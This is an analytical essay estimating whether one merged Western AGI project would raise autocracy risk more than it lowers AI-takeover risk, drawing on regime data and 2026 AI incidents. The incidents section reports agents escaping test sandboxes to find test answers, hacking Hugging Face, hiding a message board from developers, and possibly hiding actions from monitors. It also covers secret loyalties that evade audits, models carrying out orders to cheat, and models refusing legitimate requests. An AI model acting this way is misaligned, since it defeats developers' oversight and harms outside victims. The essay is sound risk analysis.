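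Elected leaders can also dismantle democracy from inside. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025. The number of democracies peaked at 95 in 2016 and has since fallen by a little under 1% a year. The report finds 44 countries becoming more autocratic and 18 becoming more democratic.

The United States, the most likely home for a single Western project, is one of the 44. Nord and colleagues no longer class it as a liberal democracy, only as an electoral one, though they found its elections largely unaffected. Since 2000, only six countries have fallen further than the United States in a single year on their index of liberal democracy. Five did so through military coups and one through a self-coup, in which a sitting leader removes the limits on their own power. The index relies on the judgments of country experts,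 so another panel might score the year differently. If these experts are right, the risk of autocracy with several projects, h0, is higher than the older record of mature democracies suggests.

### Whether concentrated power made seizure likelier

Dictators behave as if concentrated armed force is dangerous to them. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) observe in *New Data Set* that rulers with wide personal power often keep it by balancing competing groups, including the armed forces, against one another.

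In Niger, soldiers have both overthrown a ruler and helped keep one in power. General Abdourahmane Tchiani commanded the presidential guard when he overthrew the elected president in 2023. In August 2026 other officers and members of the special forces seized an airbase near the capital and fought near the presidential palace. They surrendered the same day, after the guard and Russia's Africa Corps came to Tchiani's aid (RANE, *Niger junta thwarts coup attempt with support from Russia's Africa Corps*, 2026). *Niger's failed coup exposes cracks in the military* (Cascais and Barry, 2026) connects the revolt to deep divisions in an army that fights jihadist groups with poor equipment and little pay, which are grievances AI soldiers would not have.

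The evidence on economic power is weaker. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) finds that regimes are more likely to collapse in poor countries and during economic crises, and that partly democratic regimes are especially prone to coups. It does not test whether the concentration of wealth matters. No country in any of these datasets had a company or agency with a near-monopoly on a technology that could replace most workers and soldiers.

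Seizing a country is also only the first step toward human autocracy, and the coup datasets can help estimate only the chance of that step. Suppose, for illustration, that a small group has a 10% chance of seizing the leading AI power, a 20% chance of extending its rule to the world if it does, and a 50% chance of making that rule last. The chance of human autocracy is then 1%. If a merger doubles only the chance of the initial seizure, it adds 1 percentage point. If it also doubles the chance of world rule, because no other Western project has comparable AI, it adds 3 percentage points.

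### How long autocracies last

Geddes and colleagues followed 280 autocratic regimes from 1946 to 2010, in countries with more than a million people. They define a regime as the rules for which group supplies the leaders, so it can outlast any one ruler. Leaders lasted about seven years on average before someone removed them, and regimes lasted about twice as long. Monarchies were the most durable type, with about a 2% chance of collapse each year, compared with about 13% for military regimes.

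These rates are far too high for lasting control. A regime with a 2% yearly chance of collapse has only a 13% chance of surviving a century. To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, it would need a yearly rate below 0.07%, about a thirtieth of the monarchies' rate. Estimating concentration risk therefore largely means estimating how far AI would lower the yearly rate of collapse. Someone who expects AI to change little should put the probability of human autocracy close to zero, even if they think a coup is likely.

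The durations also depend on what counts as a new regime. Djuve and colleagues cover more than 1,900 regimes, including democracies, from 1789 to 2016, and record a new one whenever the rules for choosing leaders change substantially. Geddes and colleagues count one Iranian monarchy from 1925 to 1979, while Djuve and colleagues count three regimes, divided by the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and the coup of 1953. For the same countries and years, Geddes and colleagues count 487 autocratic regimes and democratic periods, and Djuve and colleagues count 925 regimes. The longer durations from Geddes and colleagues are probably the better guide here, because a country is still an autocracy when a small group changes its own rules but stays in charge.

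### Which exits AI could close

The table lists the main ways in which regimes have ended and what AI might do to each of them.

| Exit | What it depended on | How AI could close it | What might remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coup | Officers and soldiers willing to turn on the ruler | Armed AI systems that obey only him | A rival in the ruling group takes over the systems |
| Uprising | Workers the economy needs, and soldiers who won't shoot | Automated production and policing | Very little, if automation is complete |
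| Death of the ruler | Disputes over who comes next | AI that goes on enforcing his wishes | Heirs who can change the AI's instructions |
| Defeat from outside | A foreign power of similar strength | A lead big enough to disarm every other state | A rival that kept advanced AI |
| Reform by the rulers | A decision to change the rules | AI gives them less reason to | Rulers can still choose it |

Coups ended more regimes than anything else in the data of Djuve and colleagues, if coups by civilians and members of the royal court are counted along with military ones. They also made up more than half of the roughly 145 irregular removals of leaders between 1945 and 2015, according to a count that *Leadership Transitions and Survival* takes from another dataset.

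A ruler's death matters less to a regime's survival than the argument about immortal regimes implies. Djuve and colleagues appear to find that it is the rarest way for a regime to end. Assassins killed the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat in 1981, hoping to bring down his government, but Hosni Mubarak, a member of Sadat's inner circle, took over and the regime continued. One-man dictatorships are more vulnerable to a ruler's death because they manage a succession less often than other autocracies.

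Reform from above is harder to assess. Rulers have often changed the system themselves, for example by replacing a monarchy with a republic or allowing freer elections, but some did so because they feared a revolution. Even if technology left a ruler with nothing to fear from his subjects, he could still decide to share power, but he would have less reason to.

AI would have to prevent nearly all of these exits to make a regime last. Suppose an ordinary autocracy has a 7% chance of ending each year. If AI removed 90% of that risk, the regime would have an even chance of surviving for about a century. If it removed 99%, the figure would be about a thousand years.

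The fall of an autocracy doesn't necessarily restore shared control either. Geddes and colleagues found that more than half of regime breakdowns led to another autocracy, and that fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy. Countries were less likely to become democratic if one man had held most of the power or if the regime ended violently. In the earlier example, a 30% chance that the regime would give way to a good future raised r from 1.6 to 2.3. If half of those collapses produced a new dictator instead, r would be about 1.9.

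### How much autocracies have cost their people

Living standards under autocracy vary enormously. South Koreans are many times richer than North Koreans, but Singapore and Qatar, which Nord and colleagues class as autocracies, are among the richest countries in the world. Nearly three-quarters of people now live in autocracies, many of them in reasonable comfort. Political freedom varies less, because autocracies restrict it almost by definition. Nord and colleagues also find that torture has become substantially more common in 33 countries over the past decade.

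The worst autocracies differ most from democracies in their record of mass killing. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. Tens of millions of people starved in China between 1959 and 1961, while officials reported harvests that did not exist and no free press could contradict them. Democracies have also killed on a large scale, especially in wars and colonies, but they have rarely killed a large share of their own citizens.

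Most autocracies have done nothing comparable. Even if one in twenty killed a quarter of its people, the average death toll would be 1.25% of the population. The earlier calculation for people who care mainly about those alive today assumed that autocracy kills 10%, which gave an r of 2.3. Replacing 10% with 1.25% raises r to 2.9.

It's unclear whether a worldwide autocracy with obedient AI would be better or worse than these regimes. A ruler whose power was secure would have less reason to repress people, as 80,000 Hours points out, but he would also have less need to keep them alive. Foreign armies stopped some of the worst regimes: Vietnam drove out the Khmer Rouge, and the Allies defeated Nazi Germany. A worldwide regime would have no foreign armies to stop it.

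### Whether a lack of rivals bought caution

The Manhattan Project is the usual precedent for a single AGI project, and it took at least one catastrophic risk seriously. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic bomb might start a fusion reaction in the atmosphere's nitrogen, which could have burned the whole planet. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the design work, was alarmed enough to consult a senior colleague in person. Hans Bethe checked the calculations and concluded that the reaction could not sustain itself. The project tested a bomb in July 1945. The formal report on the question, which Teller wrote with two colleagues, is dated August 1946. It also found that the atmosphere would not ignite, but recommended further work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

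The staff raised the danger themselves and checked it before the test, but secrecy kept independent scientists from reviewing their reasoning. Such calculations can be wrong. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force because its designers had misjudged how one form of lithium would behave. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

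The Manhattan Project began as a race against Germany, but it did not slow down when that race ended. By late 1944 Allied investigators had evidence that Germany was not close to building a bomb. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left for that reason. The others kept working, and their leaders pressed to hold the first test before President Truman met Stalin at Potsdam. The war with Japan and the coming rivalry with the Soviet Union had replaced the original motive. The leaders of a merged AGI project might likewise find new reasons to hurry.

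The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons until 1949, but its laboratory was still careless. In May 1946 the physicist Louis Slotin was using a screwdriver to hold two parts of a bomb core assembly apart when it slipped, and he died of radiation poisoning nine days later. A colleague had died after an accident with the same core the year before. These accidents endangered only the people in the room, so they are weak evidence of how the same laboratory would have treated a danger to everyone.

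The project is also a poor test of what a merger does, because the West had few programs to merge apart from a British one that joined it. It is mostly an example of a government starting a huge program where hardly anything existed before.

### Whether secrecy hid accidents

Soviet programs had no domestic competitors, and they had some of the worst accidents. The Mayak plant, which made plutonium for the country's first bombs, dumped radioactive waste into a river that villagers used. In 1957 a waste tank there exploded, and the authorities moved about 10,000 people away over the next two years. The government did not admit the accident until 1989. Mayak was a national monopoly racing a foreign rival, and a merged Western project would be in the same position if China kept developing AI.

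Soviet biological weapons work is a better test of what happens without an active rival. The United States gave up its offensive program in 1969, and in 1972 both countries signed a treaty banning such weapons. Although this left the Soviet Union ahead, it secretly expanded its own program, partly because it couldn't see what the Americans were doing and some of its officials believed they were cheating. In 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores, and more than 60 people died. Officials blamed contaminated meat until President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's role in 1992.

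Democracies have also hidden accidents. In 1957 a British reactor at Windscale that made plutonium for bombs caught fire. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan withheld the full inquiry report, partly to protect nuclear cooperation with the United States.

Civil nuclear power allows a closer comparison, because some countries gave it to a state monopoly and others to many companies. In the Soviet Union, tests at a plant in Lithuania in 1983 showed that inserting the control rods could briefly increase a reactor's power. The designers had still not corrected this in 1986, when operators at Chernobyl triggered the effect without knowing how serious it was. But companies also failed to warn one another. In 1977 a valve stuck open at a plant in Ohio, and the staff misread the situation and cut the emergency cooling. No effective warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, who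 made the same mistake in 1979, and a reactor core partly melted. The public learned of that accident within days, and the American industry set up a body to share safety lessons before the end of the year. France's state-owned electricity company has run dozens of similar reactors without a large release of radiation. Whether outsiders could find out about accidents seems to have mattered more than how many companies ran the reactors.

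Separate groups have also paused research without merging. In 1974 leading biologists asked laboratories around the world to suspend some experiments that combined genes from different organisms, and the laboratories largely complied until scientists agreed on safety rules at a conference the next year. The laboratories had less money at stake than AI companies do, and the pause was short.

If secrecy hides warning signs, it shrinks Δa, the reduction in misalignment risk. Suppose the extra time that a single project allows removes 5 percentage points of AI takeover risk, but concealed failures add back 2. At r = 2, the project would then break even if it added 6 points of autocracy risk, rather than 10. Public reporting of accidents would avoid this loss, though project leaders who fear foreign spies would probably resist it.

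States also chose which technologies to monopolize, and they mostly chose the dangerous ones, so the accident record can be misleading. Suppose there are 100 dangerous technologies, each with a 20% chance of a serious accident whoever runs it, and 100 safer ones with a 2% chance. If states monopolize 90 of the dangerous technologies and 10 of the safer ones, their programs have an accident rate of 18%, while everyone else's rate is about 4%, even though monopoly has no effect on safety. A fair comparison would need equally dangerous technologies with and without a state monopoly, and apart from nuclear power there are hardly any.

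## What tests of AI systems and the incidents of 2026 show

In 2026, AI agents acted on their own outside the limits their developers had set, and the developers had to decide whether to slow down. Researchers have also tested how current models treat other people and whose orders they follow. This evidence is more direct than the record of the last century's state programs, which handled materials that could leak or explode but could not act on their own. The AI systems are still weak, however, so each item changes an input to the break-even rule only a little.

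### Agents that got out of their tests

In July, Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, reported that AI agents had broken into its systems. A few days later OpenAI said that the agents were its own, according to Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*. OpenAI had been testing how well two models could hack, and the agents got out of the closed test environment to look for the test's answers. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had also taken unauthorized actions, and *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) names Claude Mythos 5 in one incident. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

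These incidents support one step in Bales's argument, that a system pursuing a goal tries to get access or resources that nobody gave it. They provide less evidence for the later steps. The agents were trying to get answers to a test, which is a serious case of reward hacking but far from an attempt to gain power over people.

How far a0 should rise depends on how much more often such incidents would happen in a world heading for AI takeover than in one where alignment eventually succeeds. This ratio can't be very high, because developers who go on to succeed would probably have early failures too. A ratio of 1.2 would raise a0 from 10% to 11.8%, and if a merger removes a quarter of the risk, Δa would rise from 2.5 points to 2.9. A ratio of 2 would raise a0 to 18.2% and Δa to 4.5 points, but that ratio seems reasonable only for someone who had been confident that developers could contain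 their agents.

OpenAI's later tests are somewhat reassuring. OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems, and the agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the internet. But they found no easy way to escape without its monitors detecting them, according to OpenAI's account, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

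The developers' own risk ratings are a weaker guide to a0. In August OpenAI decided that Astra, its newest flagship model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). That level describes what a model could do, so estimating the probability of takeover from it also requires a guess about what the model would try to do. The commentator thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds the risk reports of Anthropic and OpenAI useful and often alarming, but doubts that legally requiring them would stop a company from gaming them.

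According to Ya Libnan, many employees of the two companies believe their most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release. These employees know the systems better than outsiders do, but they may be as worried about misuse as about takeover.

### Whether competition stopped anyone from slowing down

The case for a large Δa rests on the claim that rivals can't risk slowing down. Events early in the year supported that claim. In February Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. According to the blog post Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a later pledge to slow down applied only if every rival did the same. In July the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, including OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, which they said the world lacked.

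The companies then began to pause voluntarily, at first because of incidents. In November, Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next model even though there had been no new incident, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) explains.

| When in 2026 | What stopped | For how long | Reason | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After late July | Anthropic's training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Two incidents made public in late July | Nolan |
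| August | OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, and longer for its largest planned run | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability | Help Net Security |
| September | OpenAI's training of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model got limited internet access | Asianet Newsable |
| November | Anthropic's pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks | Anthropic wanted better security and alignment first | UA.News |

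OpenAI also shelved a planned release. By the companies' own accounts, the pauses set them back. OpenAI wrote that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that it had to make such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. Its new monitoring increases the computing power needed to run the monitored models by an estimated 20%. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost much of its lead of several months as a result.

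Competition did not prevent pauses, though it may have kept them short. On 12 September the heads of the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). The day before, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui 2026) had described Altman's hope of coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals and the difficulty of getting them to agree. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan 2026) lists the obstacles as competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump. By early December Congress had passed no law to slow the laboratories down.

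The voluntary pauses lower Δa a little, because companies would take some of the same caution without a merger. If a lone project would spend 12 extra months on safety and separate companies would spend two, the merger adds only ten. A Δa of 5 points then becomes about 4.2, and at r = 2 the most autocracy risk the project may add falls from 10 points to 8.3.

The value of a few months is disputed. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small" and that a slowdown is enough, calling a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that very low risk would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore probably need an international agreement.

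Neither view does much to support merging Western companies. If Amodei is right, separate companies bound by the same law could take the time they need. If Lifland is right, even a merged Western project couldn't take enough time unless China also slowed down. A Western merger removes the most risk if the time needed is longer than competing companies would accept but shorter than the West's lead over China.

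Some people doubt that the pauses were real. The Tech Trenches post points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the November training run or will see the new one. The company also released new models on 9 November, and its shares rose about 7% the morning the delay became news, though index-fund purchases may explain part of that. Anthropic's smaller research continued. But its share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers moved from capability work to safety, security and monitoring, with more than 100 other employees to follow.

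The doubts apply at least as much to a merged project. A government laboratory does not file a prospectus, so outsiders would have even less reason to believe that it had slowed down.

### Who found the problems

Forethought's case against a merger relies partly on rival developers noticing when something is wrong inside a project. In the main incidents of 2026, the outsiders who noticed were not rivals. Hugging Face was the victim of the attack, not a competitor, and it went public before OpenAI did. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by thezvi, adds that OpenAI's agents had shared what amounted to a message board through months of training, and that the company noticed only after the attack. Victims of a lone project could also complain, but a problem that harmed nobody outside the project might go unnoticed by everyone, including its leaders.

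METR and Redwood Research, which test AI systems for safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026 and found several weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness that affected its safeguards in use, but the evaluators had not verified this when they published in October, The Straits Times reported. OpenAI had given them permission to do the review, which the head of a lone project could refuse.

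Competition for staff and reputation also encouraged safety practices, though less directly. When people take a job at Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Anthropic promised in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and OpenAI made the same promise. A project without rivals would not face this pressure. However, thezvi reports that neither company has given evaluators all the access it promised, partly because both have commercial secrets to protect. A lone project would have no domestic competitor to hide commercial secrets from, but it would probably have military secrets to protect.

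OpenAI's complaint that it doesn't know its rivals' standards is also evidence that developers see little of one another's work. If so, they are less likely to spot a secretly loyal AI system, which slightly lowers the estimate of Δh.

If victims catch a plot to seize power 30% of the time, evaluators 30% and rival companies 20%, all independently, a plot escapes all three 39% of the time. These rates are guesses. Without rivals, a plot escapes 49% of the time. If the conditional concentration risk c rises in proportion, it goes from 5% to 6.25%, and the merger in the worked example adds 1.3 points of autocracy risk. If the project also turns evaluators away, plots escape 70% of the time, c rises to 8.9% and the merger adds 3.6 points. Under these assumptions, evaluators' access matters more than the presence of rivals.

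### Whose orders the models follow

Human autocracy is easier if AI systems carry out orders that people would refuse. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) measured such a difference between AI systems and people, with small sums of money at stake. In one experiment, 390 people wrote instructions for an agent that would report ten die rolls for them, and higher reports earned them more. Some asked the agent to cheat. Another 975 people then acted as agents and had a financial reason to follow the instructions. In a second experiment with the same design, agents declared income for a tax.

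Human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible. Four language models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, carried out about 60% of them in the tax experiment and 95% in the die-roll experiment. General reminders about honesty usually failed to stop the newer models from cheating in the die-roll task. The most effective remedy was an explicit ban on false reports at the end of each user's instructions, but a would-be dictator would leave that ban out.

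The difference grows when a plan needs several agents in a row to obey. If each of five people has a 40% chance of obeying, all five obey 1% of the time. Five AI agents would all obey 8% of the time if each had a 60% chance of obeying, and 77% of the time if each had a 95% chance.

People also asked for more dishonesty when they didn't have to spell it out. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they instead set a dial between accuracy and profit, only about 15% chose full accuracy. The head of an AI project might likewise get illegal results by setting a goal, without giving an illegal order.

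Cheating for a few cents is very different from taking part in a coup, and real soldiers obey partly out of fear. The models tested are also old by the standards of late 2026. But obedient AI would raise autocracy risk with either one project or several, and it would also raise Δh, the difference between the two risks. If it doubled autocracy risk from 2% to 4% with several projects and from 3% to 6% with one, Δh would rise from 1 percentage point to 2. This experiment alone could justify only a small part of such an increase.

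*PowerBench* (2026) comes closer to the question by testing how much a model helps a user who wants to shift power, and whether that help depends on the user's nationality, the language, whom the request affects, or whether the user is a person or an AI agent. Piedrahita and colleagues (2026), whom *PowerBench* cites, found that eight models favored democratic values and leaders but were friendlier to authoritarian figures in Mandarin, including models built by American companies. A model that refuses a request in English might therefore comply in another language.

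Refusals can also help someone who has seized power. According to *Blind Refusal* (2026), language models refuse to help users evade rules even when the rules are unjust, absurd or illegitimate. Such a model might refuse to help a plotter before a coup, then refuse to help people resist him afterward because he would be making the rules.

Tests of this kind measure how a finished model responds to an ordinary user, but the people whom a merger would empower could retrain the model or use one that refuses nothing. Hidden loyalties are harder to test for. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that auditors who could only question models from the outside missed loyalties that researchers had trained into them. This makes evaluators who can examine a model's internal workings more valuable. The finding adds to Δh only if a single project would give evaluators less of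 that access than companies do now.

### Generosity when nothing is at stake

Games that economists use to study selfishness give some support to Davidson's view that AI systems may have better values than people, which would lower r. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. People give away about 28% on average. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, had eight models play the game ten times with each of ten differently worded instructions. Most models usually split the money evenly, and Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away more than half. Only Qwen leaned noticeably toward keeping the money.

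Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found something similar outside economics. A preprint of their study, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, describes 22 dilemmas the researchers gave to models and a representative sample of 285 Americans. When self-interest conflicted with the greater good, the models were more altruistic than the people. When doing the most good meant breaking a moral rule, the models preferred inaction more strongly than the people did. In a second experiment, with 490 people, most of the models also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could change their decision about the same action.

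Almost nobody should take the dictator game results at face value. Read that way, they imply that an AI ruler would leave half of the future to others and a human ruler would leave 28%. The losses would then be 0.5 under the AI and 0.72 under the human, and r would be only about 0.7. Someone who gives this reading a weight of 5%, and otherwise expects losses of 0.7 from AI takeover and 0.5 from autocracy, would lower r from 1.4 to 1.35.

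The weight is so small mainly because the models had nothing at stake. Unlike a person, a model can't spend the money it keeps. Einwiller and colleagues name the absence of self-interest as one possible explanation, along with training that makes a fair split the safe answer. Small changes in wording also affected the answers more than they should if the answers reflected stable values. Gemini was far more generous when the currency was called "BTC" than when it was called "Bitcoin".

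Results from other games are less encouraging. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) compares models that reason step by step with models that don't, in six games about cooperation and punishment. The reasoning models cooperated less and did less to enforce norms, and groups with more of them earned less in total. If this pattern continues, the generosity of today's simpler models is weak evidence of how a system capable enough to take over would behave.

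*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) finds that the company behind a model explains more of the difference in cooperation than the model's size, reasoning ability or generation. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. This wide range fits Davidson's picture of AI values as more varied than human ones. A merger would replace several companies' training methods with one, and whether that raises or lowers r depends on whose methods the merged project kept. Nobody has tested whether a model's tendency to cooperate carries over to the next generation.

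The agents that attacked Hugging Face had something to gain, so their attack is better evidence of how AI behaves under temptation than a gift of imaginary dollars. But Davidson treats respect for rules and good long-term goals as separate traits. The attack mainly shows a lack of respect for rules, so it bears on a0 much more than on r.

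## The probabilities that experts and forecasters have given

Tests and incidents can only shift an existing estimate, so the comparison still needs starting values. People have published probabilities for both kinds of takeover, but most describe how likely an outcome is overall. The break-even rule needs the difference in probability between a world with one project and a world with several, which none of the forecasters below was estimating.

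### Surveys and tournaments on AI risk

In the 2023 survey that produced the 2047 forecast, one group of respondents gave a median probability of 5% that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Another group gave a median probability of 10% that people would be unable to control advanced AI and that this would lead to the same result. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster, so a consistent person would not give it the higher probability. The second question probably drew higher answers because it described a specific way for things to go wrong.

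The question about control is close to a question about AI takeover. The broader question also covers a dictator who uses obedient AI to disempower everyone else, so its answers combine a and h.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists argued for months with superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-term questions. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI specialist put it at 3%. Most AI takeovers might leave survivors, so these figures are too low to use for a0. If a takeover has a 25% chance of causing extinction, as Greenblatt guesses, they imply takeover risks of about 1.5% and 12%. A merger that removed a quarter of the risk would then have a Δa of 0.4 or 3 percentage points. Both groups answered before the incidents of 2026, which might have changed their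 estimates.

### Greenblatt's estimates by level of effort

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (October 2025), Greenblatt estimated the risk of AI takeover for each of five levels of effort. Each successive plan needs less political will and leaves less time for safety work.

- **Plan A** depends on strong international cooperation. Countries spend about ten years on safety research while AI improves slowly and under control.
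- **Plan B** has the US government secure a lead of one to three years, which developers use for safety work.
- **Plan C** relies on the leading AI company, which spends its lead of two to nine months on misalignment and then quickly hands the remaining work to AI systems.
- **Plan D** has little support from the company itself. A small team with limited computing power tries to get useful safety research out of the AI and to prepare a handover that is plausibly safe.
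- **Plan E** involves almost no dedicated effort, so the most useful work is to build political will.

Greenblatt put the risk of takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, with the other plans in between. He concluded that people should mostly work on improving Plans C and D.

The 68-point difference can help to estimate Δa, given a judgment of how a merger would change the odds of each plan. If a merger made Plan A 5 percentage points more likely and Plan E 5 points less likely, Δa would be 5% of 68, or 3.4 points. At an r of 1.4 to 1.8, the rough translation of Greenblatt's views, this merger could add about 5 or 6 points of autocracy risk and still break even. But a merger could also replace a careful company with a project whose leader doesn't worry about misalignment. If that moved 5 points of probability from Plan A to Plan E, Δa would be −3.4 points.

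None of the plans depends on the number of projects, so they are not estimates of centralization. Plan C needs a leading company, which usually means others are behind it. A government could secure Plan B's lead by merging companies or by slowing foreign rivals. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a detailed scenario, also called Plan A, that keeps the existing companies. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the United States and China would jointly control the supply of AI chips and inspect each other's data centers. Companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba would keep training models there, under a limit on capabilities that both governments would raise together. In the mid-2030s the two countries would stop raising the limit at roughly the level of the best human experts and spend about ten years on alignment and other problems.

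Attributing all 68 points to a merger would therefore include the effects of a treaty, a decade of research and two unusually wise governments. According to thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Greenblatt thinks the 2026 plan isn't likely to happen but would still do much good if governments carried it out only partly. He thinks the plan's core is verification and strong transparency, neither of which requires a single project.

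### Lasting totalitarianism

The best-known estimates of power-concentration risk come from the economist Bryan Caplan. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), he estimated the chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* quotes the estimates he gave for several different conditions.

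| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality is cheap and accurate, and people have children as they choose | 3% |
| The same screening exists, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

Caplan put the probability of a world totalitarian government at 5% overall, 25% if only one country remains, and 0.1% if there are as many countries as today. Since such a government would presumably leave only one country, the first two estimates imply that he saw about a 20% chance of a single world state.

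A worldwide AGI project would not be a world government, but it might lead to one. If it made a single world state 10 percentage points more likely, and made it 10 points less likely that the number of countries stays the same, the risk of lasting totalitarianism would rise by about 2.5 points. This probably overstates the danger of a peaceful union, because Caplan's 25% also covers worlds that a totalitarian state has conquered. But he did worry about peaceful unions too. In a passage he quotes on Econlib (2008), he warns that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the reason for a world government, and that uniting against threats to humanity might be the greater threat.

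His thousand-year horizon makes the number hard to use. Spread evenly, a 5% probability over a thousand years is about 0.5% per century, but a constant rate makes no sense if advanced AI arrives this century and changes what a dictator can do.

80,000 Hours gives a rough estimate for roughly the next century, which multiplies three guesses:

- a 25% chance that technology will make permanent rule possible;
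- a 25% chance that some leader or group will try to use it for that;
- a 5% chance that they will succeed.

The result is 0.3%. The estimated chance of success is low partly because the authors expect the rest of the world to resist, and a merger could weaken that resistance. If the chance of success rose to 20%, the result would be about 1.25%, an increase of 0.9 percentage points.

### Rule by the head of an AI company

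Forecasters at the AI Futures Project have given guesses ranging from 2% to 20% for the probability that the head of an AI company will use AI to become dictator, given that no AI takeover happens. These are the closest published figures to c, the conditional concentration risk, but they leave out heads of government and small groups. The team said that counting groups would raise the probability. In the better ending of its scenario *AI 2027*, for example, power goes to a small oversight committee instead of one chief executive.

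Even the lowest of these estimates is about six times the 0.3% from 80,000 Hours. Much of the difference comes from whether an estimate assumes that AI will be powerful enough. Someone sure that the technology will arrive can drop the first of the three guesses behind the 0.3%, and the other two give 1.25%.

80,000 Hours treats extreme power concentration as one of the most pressing problems in the world, and stable totalitarianism as a somewhat lower priority. These rankings can be consistent, because a few people could make all the important decisions without forcing everyone into submission, as a totalitarian regime does. Human autocracy includes both cases, so 0.3% is probably too low for h even on 80,000 Hours' own view.

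### The badness ratio at which named people should favor a merger

Calculating a value of r from these estimates requires assumptions about the merger's effects, so the table uses a hypothetical merger that removes a quarter of the risk of AI takeover and raises c by half, for example from 10% to 15%. The last column gives the r above which each person or group should favor the merger.

| Whose estimates | AI takeover with several projects | Autocracy with several projects | Break-even r |
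|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, lowest guess about a dictator | 75% | 2% if AI does not take over | 0.04 |
| AI Futures Project, highest guess | 75% | 20% if AI does not take over | 0.43 |
| Participant in a debate on gradual disempowerment | 10% | 40% | 8.7 |
| Same participant, counting a quarter of the 40% | 10% | 10% | 2.2 |
| Caplan, with 1% assumed for AI takeover | 1% | 5% | 10 |

The 75% figure for the AI Futures Project comes from the racing scenario that Gan used and is not the group's overall forecast. If the risk is that high, the merger lowers it by almost 19 percentage points, so even the forecaster most worried about a dictator should favor the merger unless AI takeover is less than half as bad as autocracy.

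The participant in the debate gave both numbers in a single comment. The 10% is for misaligned AI taking over despite precautions. The 40% covers several outcomes, including extreme power concentration, the loss of democracy and gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AI takes over more of the economy and government. Only some of these outcomes are rule by a small group, and in a few of them AI might end up in control. Counting only a quarter of the 40% as human autocracy lowers the break-even r from 8.7 to 2.2, so definitions matter as much here as any disagreement about facts.

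Caplan gave no probability of AI takeover. On Econlib, he wrote that nuclear war was the only catastrophe in the book that gave him pause, and that it wasn't clear whether AI or the other dangers threatened anyone's life more than air travel does. The host of an 80,000 Hours interview later described him as doubting that AI has a meaningful chance of going terribly. Assuming a 1% risk is therefore generous, and at 0.1% the break-even r would be 100. Caplan has reason to oppose the merger on almost any view of how bad the two takeovers would be.

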